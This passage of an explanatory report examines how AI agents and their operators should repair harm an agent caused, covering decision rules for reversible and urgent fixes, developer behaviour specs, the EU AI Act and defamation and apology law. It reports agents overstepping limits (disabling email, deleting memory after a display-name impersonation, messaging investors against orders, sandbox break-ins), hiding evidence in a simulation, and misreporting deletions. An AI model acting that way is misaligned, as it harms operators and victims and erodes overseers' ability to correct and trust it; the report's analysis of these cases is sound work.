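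The most important test is whether the agent's conduct changes, but this takes time to establish. If the agent names the wrong person in one post out of 200 and hasn't improved, it still has about a 61% chance of getting through its next 100 posts without an error. The chance of an error-free run falls to 5% only when the run reaches about 600 posts. The newsletter can find out much sooner, and without risking anyone's reputation, by testing the agent on court records chosen because they involve people with similar names. It should run the same test on a copy that never apologised, in case the improvement comes from something else, such as a new software check on names, which would improve both.

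## Who should decide on a repair, the agent or a human?

Suppose the newsletter's agent rereads the court record at two in the morning and realises that the defendant isn't Ruth Amsel. The editor will be asleep until eight. The agent could withdraw the accusation by itself, or it could stop work, leave everything as it is and message the editor.

### The case for acting at once

If the agent waits six hours for the editor to wake up, much of the damage could already be done. Chuai and colleagues found that posts on X get half of their early reposts in about that time. The agent already has the court record, the text of the post and the password to the account.

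The person in charge may also not want to be involved in repairs. According to The Shamblog, MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to "respond how you want". A rule that a human must approve every repair would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, because the operator had asked not to be consulted.

People who do answer can be slow or wrong. When Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in the environments where it trains its models, a human had to rule on each warning. By spring 2026, flaws were arriving faster than people could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An editor reading a message on a phone at two in the morning would probably be no faster or more accurate.

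### The case for stopping and reporting

The agent misread the court record, and the same model is now reading it again. If it makes the opposite mistake this time, it will withdraw a true warning about a fraudster. Agents' attempts to recover from mistakes also did further harm in about a fifth of the cases that Trofimov and Novikov could confirm.

An agent can misjudge the remedy as well as the facts. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent was trying to keep a secret in its email confidential but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email client. It didn't properly check that the secret was gone. The owner lost a working email account, and the secret may still have been exposed.

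The study rates its agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. They can carry out defined tasks such as sending an email, but they can't reliably recognise when a problem is beyond them and hand it to their owner. This is a reason to distrust their repairs, but it also weakens the case for leaving repairs to a human, because an agent has to recognise a problem before it can stop and report it.

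Developers do use stop-and-report rules where they are most worried. Before a security test, Anthropic wants its outside partners to have the model try to break out of the sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic doesn't ask the model to repair the hole it found.

An agent that reports problems and asks permission before each repair also needs a reliable way to check who is replying. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the trick in a channel where it had already dealt with the researcher, because the account's user ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

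### A leaked file, a false post and a grieving family

Three invented cases separate the arguments.

Suppose an accounting firm's agent shares a payroll file through a public link. The longer the link stays open, the more strangers can copy the file, and closing it does little harm because the agent can open it again. The agent should therefore close the link immediately and confirm that it no longer works from outside. It should not delete the file, because on some services that would also delete the list of people who opened it, which the employees need in order to know how worried to be. The firm should decide whom to notify.

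In Amsel's case, the agent can hide the post within seconds, and the editor can restore it in the morning if the accusation turns out to be true. But a public retraction can't be undone once subscribers have read it, and a badly worded one might repeat the accusation or name Amsel against her wishes. The agent could draft the retraction, try to wake the editor, and put up a neutral line saying that the newsletter is checking this item.

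Suppose a hospital's booking agent texts a widow, two days after her husband died there, to say that he has missed an appointment. The agent should cancel any other messages it has queued for the family and leave further contact to a member of staff, who should probably telephone. The widow has already read the text, so a quick correction would achieve little, and a second automated message, however sympathetic, could easily hurt her more than the first.

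That answer changes if the family is likely to act on something false. If the agent gave the wrong date for the funeral, relatives may already be booking flights. A human should still decide, but the agent has to find one that night.

### Two questions that settle most cases

The examples differ in whether anyone can reverse the repair and whether delay adds harm. A simple calculation shows why these two questions matter. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right about its mistake, *B* the harm it prevents by acting now and not when a human answers, and *C* the harm it does if it is wrong. Acting at once is better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

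*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Urgency makes *B* larger and reversibility makes *C* smaller. With some illustrative values:

| Repair | *B* | *C* | How sure the agent must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the post about Amsel | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Emailing a retraction to every subscriber | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| Sending the widow an apology | 1 | 30 | 97% |

Even an agent with poor judgment should hide the post. But few agents that have just made a serious mistake warrant 97% confidence in their judgment of what a widow wants to read.

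The weakness of the formula is that the agent would be estimating all three numbers itself. It is safer for the operator to sort the possible repairs in advance:

| Can someone reverse the repair? | Does delay add harm? | Who decides | Acts of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent, which then reports at once | Stopping; hiding a post or marking it as disputed; closing access to a leaked file; adding a temporary rule that blocks a repeat |
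| Yes | Little | A human, from the agent's proposal, during working hours | Undoing a change to the operator's own records, such as the blocklist entry; permanent changes to the agent's instructions |
| No | Yes | A human, whom the agent contacts urgently | Public retraction or correction; disclosure to the people harmed or to the authorities; an urgent compensating action, such as a refund to someone who needs the money |
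| No | Little | A human, without hurry | Apology; redress; permanent deletion |

Disclosure to the operator is an exception. The agent can't take back a report, but a mistaken one wastes only a few minutes, so the agent should always send one.

The third row is the hardest because the human may not answer. The operator should name a second person to contact and list what the agent may do if neither replies within, say, an hour. For the newsletter, that list might contain only the neutral notice. An agent with no such list can hide the post, so that the accusation doesn't stay up all night and the agent doesn't publish a retraction nobody approved.

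The classification can also be wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues' tests of Atomix showed how much damage one wrong label can do, so operators should treat a tool as irreversible when they aren't sure.

### When a complaint keeps growing

Having a human decide on the repair also protects the agent from excessive demands by the person it harmed. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named six researchers without their consent. It first offered one of them a proportionate remedy, but eventually agreed to leave its own server.

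The researcher dismissed the offer to remove the name and demanded to see the document, which the agent showed. The researcher then said that deleting everything was the only way to prevent another violation, and the agent removed names, email addresses and descriptions of people's work from its memory file and daily logs. It offered to delete the entire memory file, then changed its mind and called the demand disproportionate. The researcher accused it of lying.

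That accusation had some basis, because the agent had said "the record is gone" while the names were still in the working text of its current session. A second researcher noticed that it still knew of someone it claimed to have forgotten. Its explanation was accurate but sounded like an excuse. Each imprecise statement made the next demand harder to refuse. An agent that says exactly what it has and hasn't deleted gives a hostile complainant much less to use against it.

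The agent did refuse to wipe its memory file completely, even in exchange for forgiveness. More than an hour after it began promising to leave, its owner told it that the server belonged to the agent and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. After this one message, the agent immediately agreed to stay, but the deletions were not reversed.

In another of the study's tests, the agents recognised and resisted an attempt at manipulation. This is harder to do when the complaint is justified, and victims are often right to reject a first offer, as Amsel would be if the newsletter offered only a silent deletion.

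The decision table works better here. The agent can take a name out of a public post on its own, because that is urgent and reversible, but the owner should decide whether to wipe logs, which is irreversible and can wait. An operator could also require the agent to pass any complaint that continues after the first repair to a human. A manipulator would then have to persuade someone who isn't trying to make amends, and a sincere victim would lose little as long as the human answers promptly.

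### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that train models publish documents describing how the models should behave, and these documents have some effect. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided Anthropic's 30,000-word constitution for Claude into 205 rules and found that newer models, trained on the document, were much less likely to break them than older ones.

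The first core value Lawfare lists from the constitution is being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Under the constitution, Claude should take responsibility for its mistakes and learn from them without punishing itself. It should be particularly cautious before destructive actions, when a human's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This broadly supports the table. Claude should also consider harm to outsiders when it decides what to do, but the constitution has no specific procedure for notifying or compensating an outsider whom Claude has already harmed.

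OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), describes almost exactly what happened to Amsel. Among possible "execution errors" it lists sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media may amplify. The remedies in that passage are to control side effects, avoid errors, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and keep users informed. Most of these apply before the harm occurs. The passage mentions informing the user but not the person whom the false statement describes.

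OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in details that their instructions leave out "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Withdrawing a false warning could reasonably count as a detail of running an honest newsletter, but it could also count as an unapproved side effect.

An agent and the human it works for may disagree about a repair. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which models were assistants on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing his company. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a notice saying that there was $180,000 to distribute. It then found records showing that Marcus had subtracted a $35,000 "consulting fee" for himself before arriving at that figure. The agent told the company's lawyer. Later, although Marcus had ordered it to stop, it wrote to investors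 asking them not to rely on the notice.

Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure, even if it was ethically motivated. The warning was irreversible, it drew on the user's private files, and it could have put Marcus in serious legal trouble if the agent had misunderstood. They cite the Model Spec, which forbids a model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and the constitution, under which Claude should raise concerns before it starts a task. On their reading, the agent should have refused to help further.

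Refusing would have prevented the next misleading message but left the first one uncorrected. The agent had sent the first message itself, so its warning retracted its own statement as well as blowing the whistle, and the part that Lynch and colleagues quote accuses nobody. Their objection is still strong, because an agent that may override its user whenever it suspects fraud will sometimes override an innocent user. The lawyer had told Marcus not to send any notice until she approved the figure. If the company had named her in advance as the contact for errors in investor messages, the agent could have asked her to correct the notice without deciding who was guilty.

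A newer document, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than break the rules to complete it.

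These rules would sensibly stop an agent from breaking into the forum to delete the copied accusation about Amsel. They don't settle what the agent still owes her. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft has asked for comments on the draft, so the company could still add something on this.

Critics have suggested that such a rule might come from human rights law. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that Anthropic gives Claude a professional's discretion, although Claude has no licence to lose and cannot be liable. They recommend using human rights law, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, to define the constitution's undefined ethical terms. Access to remedy for victims is one of the three pillars of those principles, so this would cover harmed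 third parties, whom the developers' rules mostly leave out.

### Keeping the evidence

A repair can destroy the record of what went wrong, and sometimes the operator wants it to. In another run of the investor simulation, Marcus asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet by removing the line that recorded the $35,000 transfer, which he called outdated and confusing. The agent removed the line, but refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved the payment.

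Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In 119 of the 260 runs, the model created or changed a company record in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did this in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers had searched for a scenario that produced failures and had developed it mostly against two models. The results do show that many agents will destroy evidence if someone describes it as cleaning up.

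Evidence can also disappear without anyone intending it. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that defined its personality, and The Shamblog reports that the agent's operator doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added or changed. So no one can say whether a person or the agent wrote one of the instructions that may have led to the attack. The agent in *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, kept a version history of its memory file and could show the researcher which lines it had removed.

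Before any repair begins, the newsletter's software should save the post, the court record and the agent's log where the agent can't change them. This makes quick action much safer, because the editor can later see what the agent did and why. Saving copies also makes it possible to meet victims' different wishes. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record, while an employee whose salary leaked wants the figure out of public view immediately. The accounting firm can remove the figure and keep a locked copy for as long as investigators need it.

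### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act also deal with the conflict between fixing a system and preserving evidence. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also tell the system's distributors and, where relevant, the deployers who use it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

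Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report one as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and within these limits after learning of it:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
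- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider may file an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can still take the immediate action Article 20 requires by disabling the system on the first day, which preserves it, and modifying it only after telling the authorities.

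The time limits run from when someone becomes aware of the incident. If Article 73 had applied to the false murder tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic would have met the 15-day limit despite the 81-day delay, because most of that time passed before it found the tip. Under both articles, reports go to authorities and businesses, and neither article requires the provider to tell the person it harmed.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that writes warnings for a consumer newsletter is probably in neither group, so the rules probably wouldn't help Amsel even then.

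Developers of general-purpose models already have separate duties. Under Article 55, the developer of a model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

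The first big test of the Act may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test that accidentally reaches the internet counts as real-world testing.

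The Commission will also have to decide how much credit to give for disclosure. It knows about these break-ins largely because the companies made them public. A heavy fine for the break-ins could discourage other developers from searching their own records, while a fine for late or incomplete reporting would give them a reason to search sooner.

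## How do repair and apology affect legal liability?

If Ruth Amsel sues over the false accusation of fraud, both sides will look at what the newsletter did once it learned of the mistake. A prompt correction can reduce what it owes her. An apology can help settle the case, but it can also prove that the newsletter knew the accusation was false and left it online. The rules vary widely between countries and between US states.

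### Who answers for what an agent says

Nobody can sue an agent, so courts have to decide which person or company is liable for what it says. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

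An Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the company would update it. The tribunal noted this admission but didn't rely on it to establish fault. Air Canada also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but the tribunal deducted nothing because Moffatt hadn't accepted it. Similarly, if an agent emails Amsel a voucher, it probably won't reduce her claim unless she accepts it.

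Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the Moffatt decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. But higher courts elsewhere have since reached similar results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes a Munich ruling of May 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combine sources into a new text and make claims found in none of those sources. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability on other legal grounds, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that the Munich judges worried victims would have no remedy if the law treated an overview like an ordinary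 search result.

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took proper care or that something else caused the loss.

All these rulings concern text that a company displayed in its own product, not an accusation that an agent posted by itself. The reasoning should still apply to the newsletter, which gave its agent an account and let it publish under the newsletter's name. It is much less clear when Amsel could also sue the developer, because Google both made the model and published the text, whereas the newsletter chose and deployed someone else's model. Liability is also of little use to a victim who can't find the operator. Scott Shambaugh couldn't find MJ Rathbun's operator until the operator came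 forward, and even then the operator remained anonymous.

In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a different solution, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A new legal form, the AIC, would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Victims would then have a named defendant, but they could collect only what the firm owned. Unless the law also required such firms to hold capital or insurance, people could use them to protect their own money from agents' debts.

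### What a retraction does to a libel claim

In many American states, people who want full damages for libel have to request a correction first. California's rule covers daily and weekly news publications, online as well as in print. The victim must send a written demand within 20 days of learning about the statement, and the publisher then has three weeks to run a correction roughly as prominent as the original. If the publisher does this, or the victim never asks, the victim can recover only "special damages", meaning provable losses to their property, business or occupation.

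Suppose this rule covers the newsletter. If the newsletter corrects the accusation in time, Amsel can still claim the income she lost when her largest client left, but nothing for humiliation or general damage to her reputation. If it ignores her, she can claim for all of these. So the newsletter shouldn't let its agent handle the inbox unsupervised, because the agent might answer Amsel's demand with a sympathetic message and let the three weeks pass without correcting the post.

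Georgia similarly bars punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, unless the victim has asked for a correction or retraction. The rule came up in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons: a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown fault, and he had no recoverable damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual loss (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog), and the ABA Journal reports that he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction. Asking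 takes a victim little effort, but it wouldn't have saved Walters's case, because the other two reasons would still have applied.

A request also puts the publisher on notice. Public figures in the United States have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It is much harder for a company to claim it didn't know if it goes on publishing a statement after a detailed complaint.

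The Delaware Superior Court case *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) involves requests to correct an AI system's false statements. In December 2023, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, publicly complained that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him and asked the company to retract and correct them. A Google employee corresponded with him for two months, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements dated after those letters, including accounts of invented sexual assaults and a shooting. Google has said that his complaints mostly concern Bard errors it addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

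On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. She noted, among other things, that courts have allowed a refusal to retract to support an inference of actual malice. She distinguished *Walters*, where the evidence had already been gathered and nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. She decided only that Starbuck's claims are possible, which is a low bar. He must still prove that the particular people responsible at Google acted with actual malice.

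That last requirement could be hard to apply when agents handle complaints, because it is unclear whether the newsletter knows what Amsel's email says if only its agent has read it. Judge Adams did not have to decide a question like this, although she declined to assume that telling Google's legal department was insufficient. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that purposeful avoidance of the truth can establish actual malice, so an operator who arranges never to see complaints may not be able to rely on ignorance as a defence. As a private person, Amsel needs to prove only negligence to recover her actual losses, but she would need to prove actual malice to get punitive damages if the accusation is a matter of public concern.

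### Apologising without correcting

James Keene's suit against Google is the clearest warning against apologising without fixing the problem. Keene, an author who says he was an FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained three times in 2025, and that Google "privately apologized" and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He says false statements about him continued until late September 2026, though the later ones were different, such as that he had been a drug "kingpin". His complaint cites Google's failure to correct the false statements over 17 months as proof of actual malice.

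Google hasn't answered the amended complaint, and nobody has proved these allegations. If they are true, the apology hurts Google because it shows that the company knew about the first falsehoods. If Google had also stopped the falsehoods, it could have pointed to the apology as evidence of good faith.

Starbuck's other suit, against Meta, went differently. He sued in April 2025 because Meta's chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Within about a day of the suit, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that an earlier fix hadn't addressed the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. The apology didn't prevent a settlement, but it isn't possible to tell how much it contributed to one.

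Amsel's position is most like that of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers said they had seen in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one customer gave up a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The post describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of losses. The company has estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

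| Case | What bears on repair | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | He never asked for a retraction | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | A senior executive apologised publicly | Settled in August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A denial by the victim didn't win back a customer | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026, with no reported ruling on the merits |
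| Starbuck v. Google | Google allegedly ignored repeated notices | Survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Google allegedly apologised but didn't correct | Partly survived a motion to dismiss; amended in October 2026 |

### Two European approaches to correction

English law rewards a publisher that repairs the harm completely. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can make an "offer of amends", promising to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation. If the victim accepts, the libel case ends, and a judge sets the compensation if the two sides can't agree. Judges reduce the sum substantially when a publisher makes such an offer, as in the actor Jimmy Nail's 2004 case, where the reduction was half. If the victim refuses, the offer is a defence unless the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was false and referred to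 the victim. An editor who learned of the mistake only from Amsel could therefore use this defence.

In Germany, a correction may not be enough to avoid an injunction. The Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), concerned two publishing companies that an AI Overview had linked to subscription scams. Their lawyers sent Google a formal demand on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. By the publishers' account, a very similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Later the text changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

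The court issued the injunction anyway, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts generally presume that someone who has made an unlawful statement may repeat it, until they sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if they do. This is a sensible rule for AI systems, which can produce the same falsehood again after a correction. Such an undertaking binds the operator, unlike an agent's promise to improve. Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

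### Could "I caused this" be used against the operator?

Suppose the newsletter's agent emails Amsel: "I caused this. I confused you with someone else, and I am sorry." The newsletter's lawyer would want to prevent that email from being used as evidence in court.

Laws that protect apologies might seem to help. Massachusetts passed the first American one in 1986, and most states now have one, but they are usually narrow. These four show the range:

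| Law | What it protects | The agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| California Evidence Code, section 1160 | Sympathy after an accident that injured or killed someone, but not admissions of fault | Not covered |
| Colorado's statute of 2003 | Apologies by health-care providers, including admissions of fault | Not covered |
| British Columbia's Apology Act (2006) | Apologies "by or on behalf of a person" in almost any matter, including admissions of fault | Possibly covered, if the operator authorised it |
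| UK Compensation Act 2006, section 2 | An apology doesn't by itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty | Little help in a libel case |

Other Canadian provinces, including Ontario, have laws like British Columbia's. These laws are written for apologies that a person makes, directly or through someone else. If an agent apologises without anyone's knowledge, it is doubtful that it does so on the operator's behalf. An operator that wants the protection should authorise apologies in advance or, better still, write them itself.

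American federal courts would also have to consider the hearsay rule, which bars using out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. The rule has an exception for statements by a party's own agent or employee about a matter within their job. If a human reporter at the newsletter had written "I caused this", Amsel could use it against the newsletter.

An AI agent isn't an agent in that legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But this may not help the newsletter, because the federal rules define a hearsay statement as something a person asserts. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that a location marker that Google Earth had generated automatically wasn't hearsay, since no person had asserted anything. On that reasoning, the hearsay rule wouldn't exclude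 the email, and Amsel wouldn't need the exception for agents. Alternatively, a court could treat the email as the newsletter's own statement, much as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot.

Either way, the court must decide whether the email is reliable enough to admit and how much it proves. That is a serious obstacle, because agents apologise readily and are sometimes wrong about their own actions. The Replit agent that confessed to deleting a database also wrongly said that nobody could restore it. In 2025 a committee of the US federal courts proposed Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses.

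*Starbuck* seems to be the closest any court has come to the question. Starbuck relied on statements from Google's AI to claim that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately built it to damage people its executives disagreed with politically. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't accuse the AI of habitually producing false statements and then ask the court to believe these ones. Judge Adams replied, in effect, that these ones might be true, and that she couldn't rule this out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

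The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) takes the opposite view, that an AI's statements are neither admissions by the company nor evidence of the facts. This is surely right for the claim about executives' motives, because a chatbot cannot look up why its makers built it as they did and will often agree with whatever a user suggests. The objection is weaker for an agent that reports from its log that it matched a surname and ignored an address. That report can be checked against the log, which is better evidence than the apology. No court appears to have decided at trial whether an AI agent's admission proves anything against its operator.

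Even if the court admits the email as evidence, "I caused this" doesn't establish liability. Amsel would still have to show that the newsletter was careless, for example because it let an agent accuse named people without a human check.

### Fixes, offers and deleted evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a product defect if the measure would have made the harm less likely. If the newsletter starts checking names after the Amsel affair, she can't use the change to prove that it should have checked them before. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a check was feasible if the newsletter denies it.

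The rule against using later safety measures to prove negligence protects a developer's fixes better than its explanations of what went wrong. Many federal courts have held that an investigation into an accident isn't itself a safety measure, so a frank report can be admitted even when the changes it led to are excluded. For example, a court would probably exclude Anthropic's retraining of its models after their break-ins as proof of negligence. But it could well admit the statement, in the company's account of the break-ins, that releasing Mythos 5 without some of its safety training had been a mistake. Lawyers who know this will tend to advise developers to make more fixes but say less about the causes.

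Federal Rule of Evidence 408 protects offers to settle a disputed claim, and what people say while negotiating. An agent's email to someone who hasn't yet complained probably falls outside it. Many liability policies also forbid the policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent. British Columbia's law prevents an apology from voiding the apologiser's insurance, but an operator elsewhere should read its policy before it allows an agent to apologise.

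A hasty repair can also make the newsletter's legal position worse. Once the newsletter expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If its agent deletes the post and the log, and nobody can recover them, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the loss. If the newsletter meant to deprive Amsel of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the newsletter. The newsletter can avoid this by saving copies of the post and the log before its agent takes anything down.

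### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, though they must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

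The directive covers only death, injury to body or mind, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A stranger could have a claim if an agent destroyed their family photographs. Amsel probably couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover a damaged reputation or a lost client. She might have a claim if the accusation caused a medically recognised depression, but she would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her illness.

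The directive also treats repair differently from Rule 407. Courts may consider a recall or other safety intervention when deciding whether a product was defective, although a recall doesn't create a presumption that it was. Releasing a better version later doesn't by itself make the old one defective. These rules appear to give a developer a small reason to issue a quiet update rather than announce a recall.

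But the directive also makes it risky for manufacturers to stay silent. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Manufacturers also stay liable for defects caused by missing safety updates that were within their control. A developer that knows its agent confuses people with similar names, and does nothing, can't defend itself by saying it shipped the product before anyone found the fault. The EU AI Act's separate duties to report serious incidents don't provide compensation.

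### The right to have false data corrected

European data protection law is more useful to Amsel. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. The organisation must also tell everyone it gave the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For a newsletter with a subscriber list, that duty comes close to requiring the correction Amsel wants. The newsletter might claim one of the exemptions member states make for journalism, though it is debatable whether an automated posting service deserves one.

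Correcting a model is harder than correcting a mailing list. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, including the number and sex of his children and his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

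Noyb also rejected the idea that a disclaimer saying ChatGPT can make mistakes satisfies the duty of accuracy. American companies have had more success with disclaimers, which helped OpenAI defeat Walters's lawsuit. In practice, the dispute is over what counts as a correction. A filter that blocks a false answer protects the public as long as it works, but it doesn't remove whatever in the model produced the answer, and a differently worded question may get past it.

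In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an apology can be sufficient compensation under the GDPR for non-financial harm, provided that it makes up for the harm in full. The case concerned a Latvian consumer agency that had made a video imitating a journalist without his consent. The court also held that a wrongdoer's good attitude doesn't justify paying less than the harm requires. It seems right to judge an agent's apology the same way, by how far it makes up for the victim's harm, and the apology emailed at two in the morning would usually fail that test.

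### Do apology laws reduce claims?

Legislators passed apology laws largely because they expected patients who received an apology to sue less often. The evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from medicine. In *What's an Apology Worth?* (2011), Ho and Liu compared the change in malpractice payments after American states adopted these laws with the change in states without them. They estimated that an apology reduced the average payment by $32,000.

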